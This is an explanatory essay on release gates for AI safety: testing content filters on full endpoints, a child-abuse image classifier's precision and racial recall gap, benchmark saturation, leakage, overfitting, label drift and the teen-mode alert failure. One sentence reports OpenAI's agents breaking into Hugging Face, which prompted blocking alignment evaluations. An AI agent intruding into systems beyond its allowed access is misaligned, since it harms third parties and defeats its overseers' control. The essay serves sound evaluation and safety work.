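An added safeguard can be a sound reason to release a model, but only if someone tests it. OpenAI runs the production benchmarks without system-level safeguards, which is the right way to detect a change in the model. If a filter is supposed to make up for that change, the team also needs to run the benchmarks on the whole endpoint with the filter switched on, to check whether it stops the responses that the new model gets wrong.

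OpenAI also uses tests that can stop a deployment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations for Astra-based models, which check for misbehaviour by the model itself. It also introduced a period of restricted use before wider internal access, and paused workloads that didn't comply with the new safeguards. These measures don't concern hate or self-harm content, but they show that a company can use blocking tests for some risks and a published judgement for others.

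### Launching an image classifier

Launching a filter raises similar questions, and a recent example from another area has unusually detailed public evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for detecting abusive images that vetted organisations can use for free. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card that covers offline tests, online tests and partner trials in separate sections. The figures below are all for the classifier, not a served model.

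Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's own figures, which indicate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool and find roughly as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. That matches the company's estimate that the new classifier's flags were about twice as likely to be correct. Reviewers would have about half as many images to check, with little or no loss of recall.

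The partners' results are harder to combine because they measure different things, so a release gate would need a separate condition for each. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a form of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall on one kind of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which also depends on the company's rules for bans.

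The demographic results are the strongest reason to hesitate. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. A minimum for overall recall could easily miss this gap. If a tenth of the images carried that tag and recall on the rest averaged 87%, overall recall would be 84%, and the classifier would pass a minimum of 80%.

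Setting a separate minimum recall for each group would block the release, but then investigators would have to keep using the old tool, which might be just as bad for Black children or worse. A more useful condition is that no group's recall falls below the old tool's, with a deadline for narrowing the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues don't oppose the launch. They welcome the disclosure and expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement. They also note that other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether an alternative would protect Black children better.

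### How a gate loses its value

Versions can keep passing a release gate long after it has stopped detecting problems. The most visible cause is saturation, when nearly every version gets nearly every item right. For this reason, OpenAI replaced its standard test for disallowed content and later dropped two tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads).

The remedy is to add harder items, but the old ones are still worth running. If a filter that always blocks 199 or 200 of the easy items suddenly blocks 170, something has broken. The team also has to run the approved version of the filter on the new items to get a baseline, because scores on the two sets aren't comparable. OpenAI similarly warns about comparing scores across its system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change between them.

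Leakage does the same damage but is harder to notice. If test items end up in a filter's training data, the filter may block them and still miss similar text. AILuminate's hidden prompts reduce this risk, but a company that tests a vendor's endpoint has to send its items to the vendor, who may keep them. A contract that forbids training on the items helps, as does a small supply of new ones. If the example endpoint's team writes 20 harmful items per subcategory for each major release, it gets 360 that no filter has been trained on. A filter that blocks 98% of the old items and 90% of the new ones has probably been trained on the old ones, unless the new ones are harder. Running an older filter on both sets would help show whether they are.

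A team can also overfit to its own release gate without leaking any test items, by adjusting the filter and retesting until a version passes. A filter with a true recall of 90% has about a 9% chance of reaching a 93% floor on 200 random items. If ten such versions were tested independently, the chance that at least one would pass is about 62%. Results on the same items aren't independent, so the real figure will differ, but the team should still limit the number of attempts and confirm a pass on items the engineers haven't seen.

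It helps if those items also come from a different source. When OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to adversarial prompts, it had attacker models write the prompts, and half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had not been used to generate training data. A model that had only learned to resist the attackers used in training would do worse on that half. The example endpoint's team could do the same with a supplier whose items never go to the engineers.

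A policy change can make old labels wrong. If the team decides that a chatbot may discuss extreme diets in general terms, the benchmark will keep penalizing filters for allowing such answers and crediting them for blocking them until someone relabels the items. Each label needs the version number of the policy it follows, and the release gate should not run on labels from an older version. The team also has to rescore the approved filter under the new labels, or it may attribute a score difference to the new filter when the policy change caused it.

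A vendor can change its filter without notice, and the change won't trigger the operator's release gate because the operator hasn't released anything. Where the vendor offers fixed versions, the operator should use one. Otherwise, it can run the core set every night and compare each item's score with the previous night's. An unchanged filter should return almost identical scores for identical text, so if 40 verdicts change overnight, the operator can conclude without a significance test that something has changed. It should then run the full gate as if it had installed a new filter itself.

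The baseline can also change. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from the figures published at launch. An operator can avoid this problem by storing the approved version's output on every benchmark item. A language model's output varies from run to run, so for tests of the whole endpoint the operator should store several responses to each prompt.

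### From a passed benchmark to a safe release

When a manager reads that a version passed and approves it as safe, the reasoning is roughly:

1. The test items represent what users will send.
2. The labels are right.
3. The grader judges responses accurately.
4. There are enough items to reveal a serious fault.
5. The system that ships is the system that the team tested.
6. The system passed.
7. Therefore, the release is safe.

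A gate is more reliable for blocking bad releases than for certifying good ones, because a pass is meaningful only if all of the first five premises are true, while a failure can be meaningful with fewer. If the endpoint gives instructions for suicide in response to one test prompt, and a person confirms it, the team has found a real fault even if the prompt is unusual and the rest of the test set is poor.

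The first premise is the hardest to defend. Nobody can sample the requests users will make next year, and the items in a grid reflect the harms its designers thought of. AILuminate, for instance, tests single exchanges, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that hazards can emerge over longer dialogue. They limit the results to particular hazards and uses, and write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". A random sample of live traffic makes the premise more credible for ordinary requests, but not for rare harms, because it contains too few examples of them.

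Trained people can produce accurate labels, at least for clear cases, if they follow detailed guidelines and someone audits the results. But these labels only record what the policy requires, and a policy may permit a curt refusal to someone in despair.

The premise about the grader matters only when the team tests the whole endpoint, not the filter alone. In that case, the grader's mistakes can make the endpoint look safer or less safe than it is. The danger is a grader that misses the same violations as the filter. Human review of responses that passed is the only direct check. If a team reads 300 of them and finds no violations, up to about 1% of the responses that passed may still be violations.

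The fourth premise is the easiest to test because a team can calculate in advance how much data it needs. If the filter blocks all 200 items in a subcategory, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. An endpoint that receives 1,000 such requests a day could then let through up to 15 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm, so a team should work out this number before it calls the result a pass.

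The last premise often fails because different teams test the model, set the filter's thresholds and build the app. Even results in the same document can come from different systems. In the Astra card, OpenAI ran the production benchmarks without system-level safeguards, but ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group. Both choices are reasonable, as long as readers don't assume the two sets of scores come from the same configuration.

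ChatGPT's mode for teenagers shows that a product can perform much worse than its model's score suggests. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm in OpenAI's difficult tests for users under 18. That October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk", based on more than 4,000 prompts tried before and after the mode's launch. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parent received no alerts.

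These results are compatible because the score of 0.987 measures whether the model's replies complied with policy, while the alerts depend on another part of the product. OpenAI may also reserve alerts for more acute danger than the testers expressed, in which case the policy differs from what parents expect. A release gate for this product would need a test that sends such messages from a linked teenage account and checks whether the parent's phone receives the alert.
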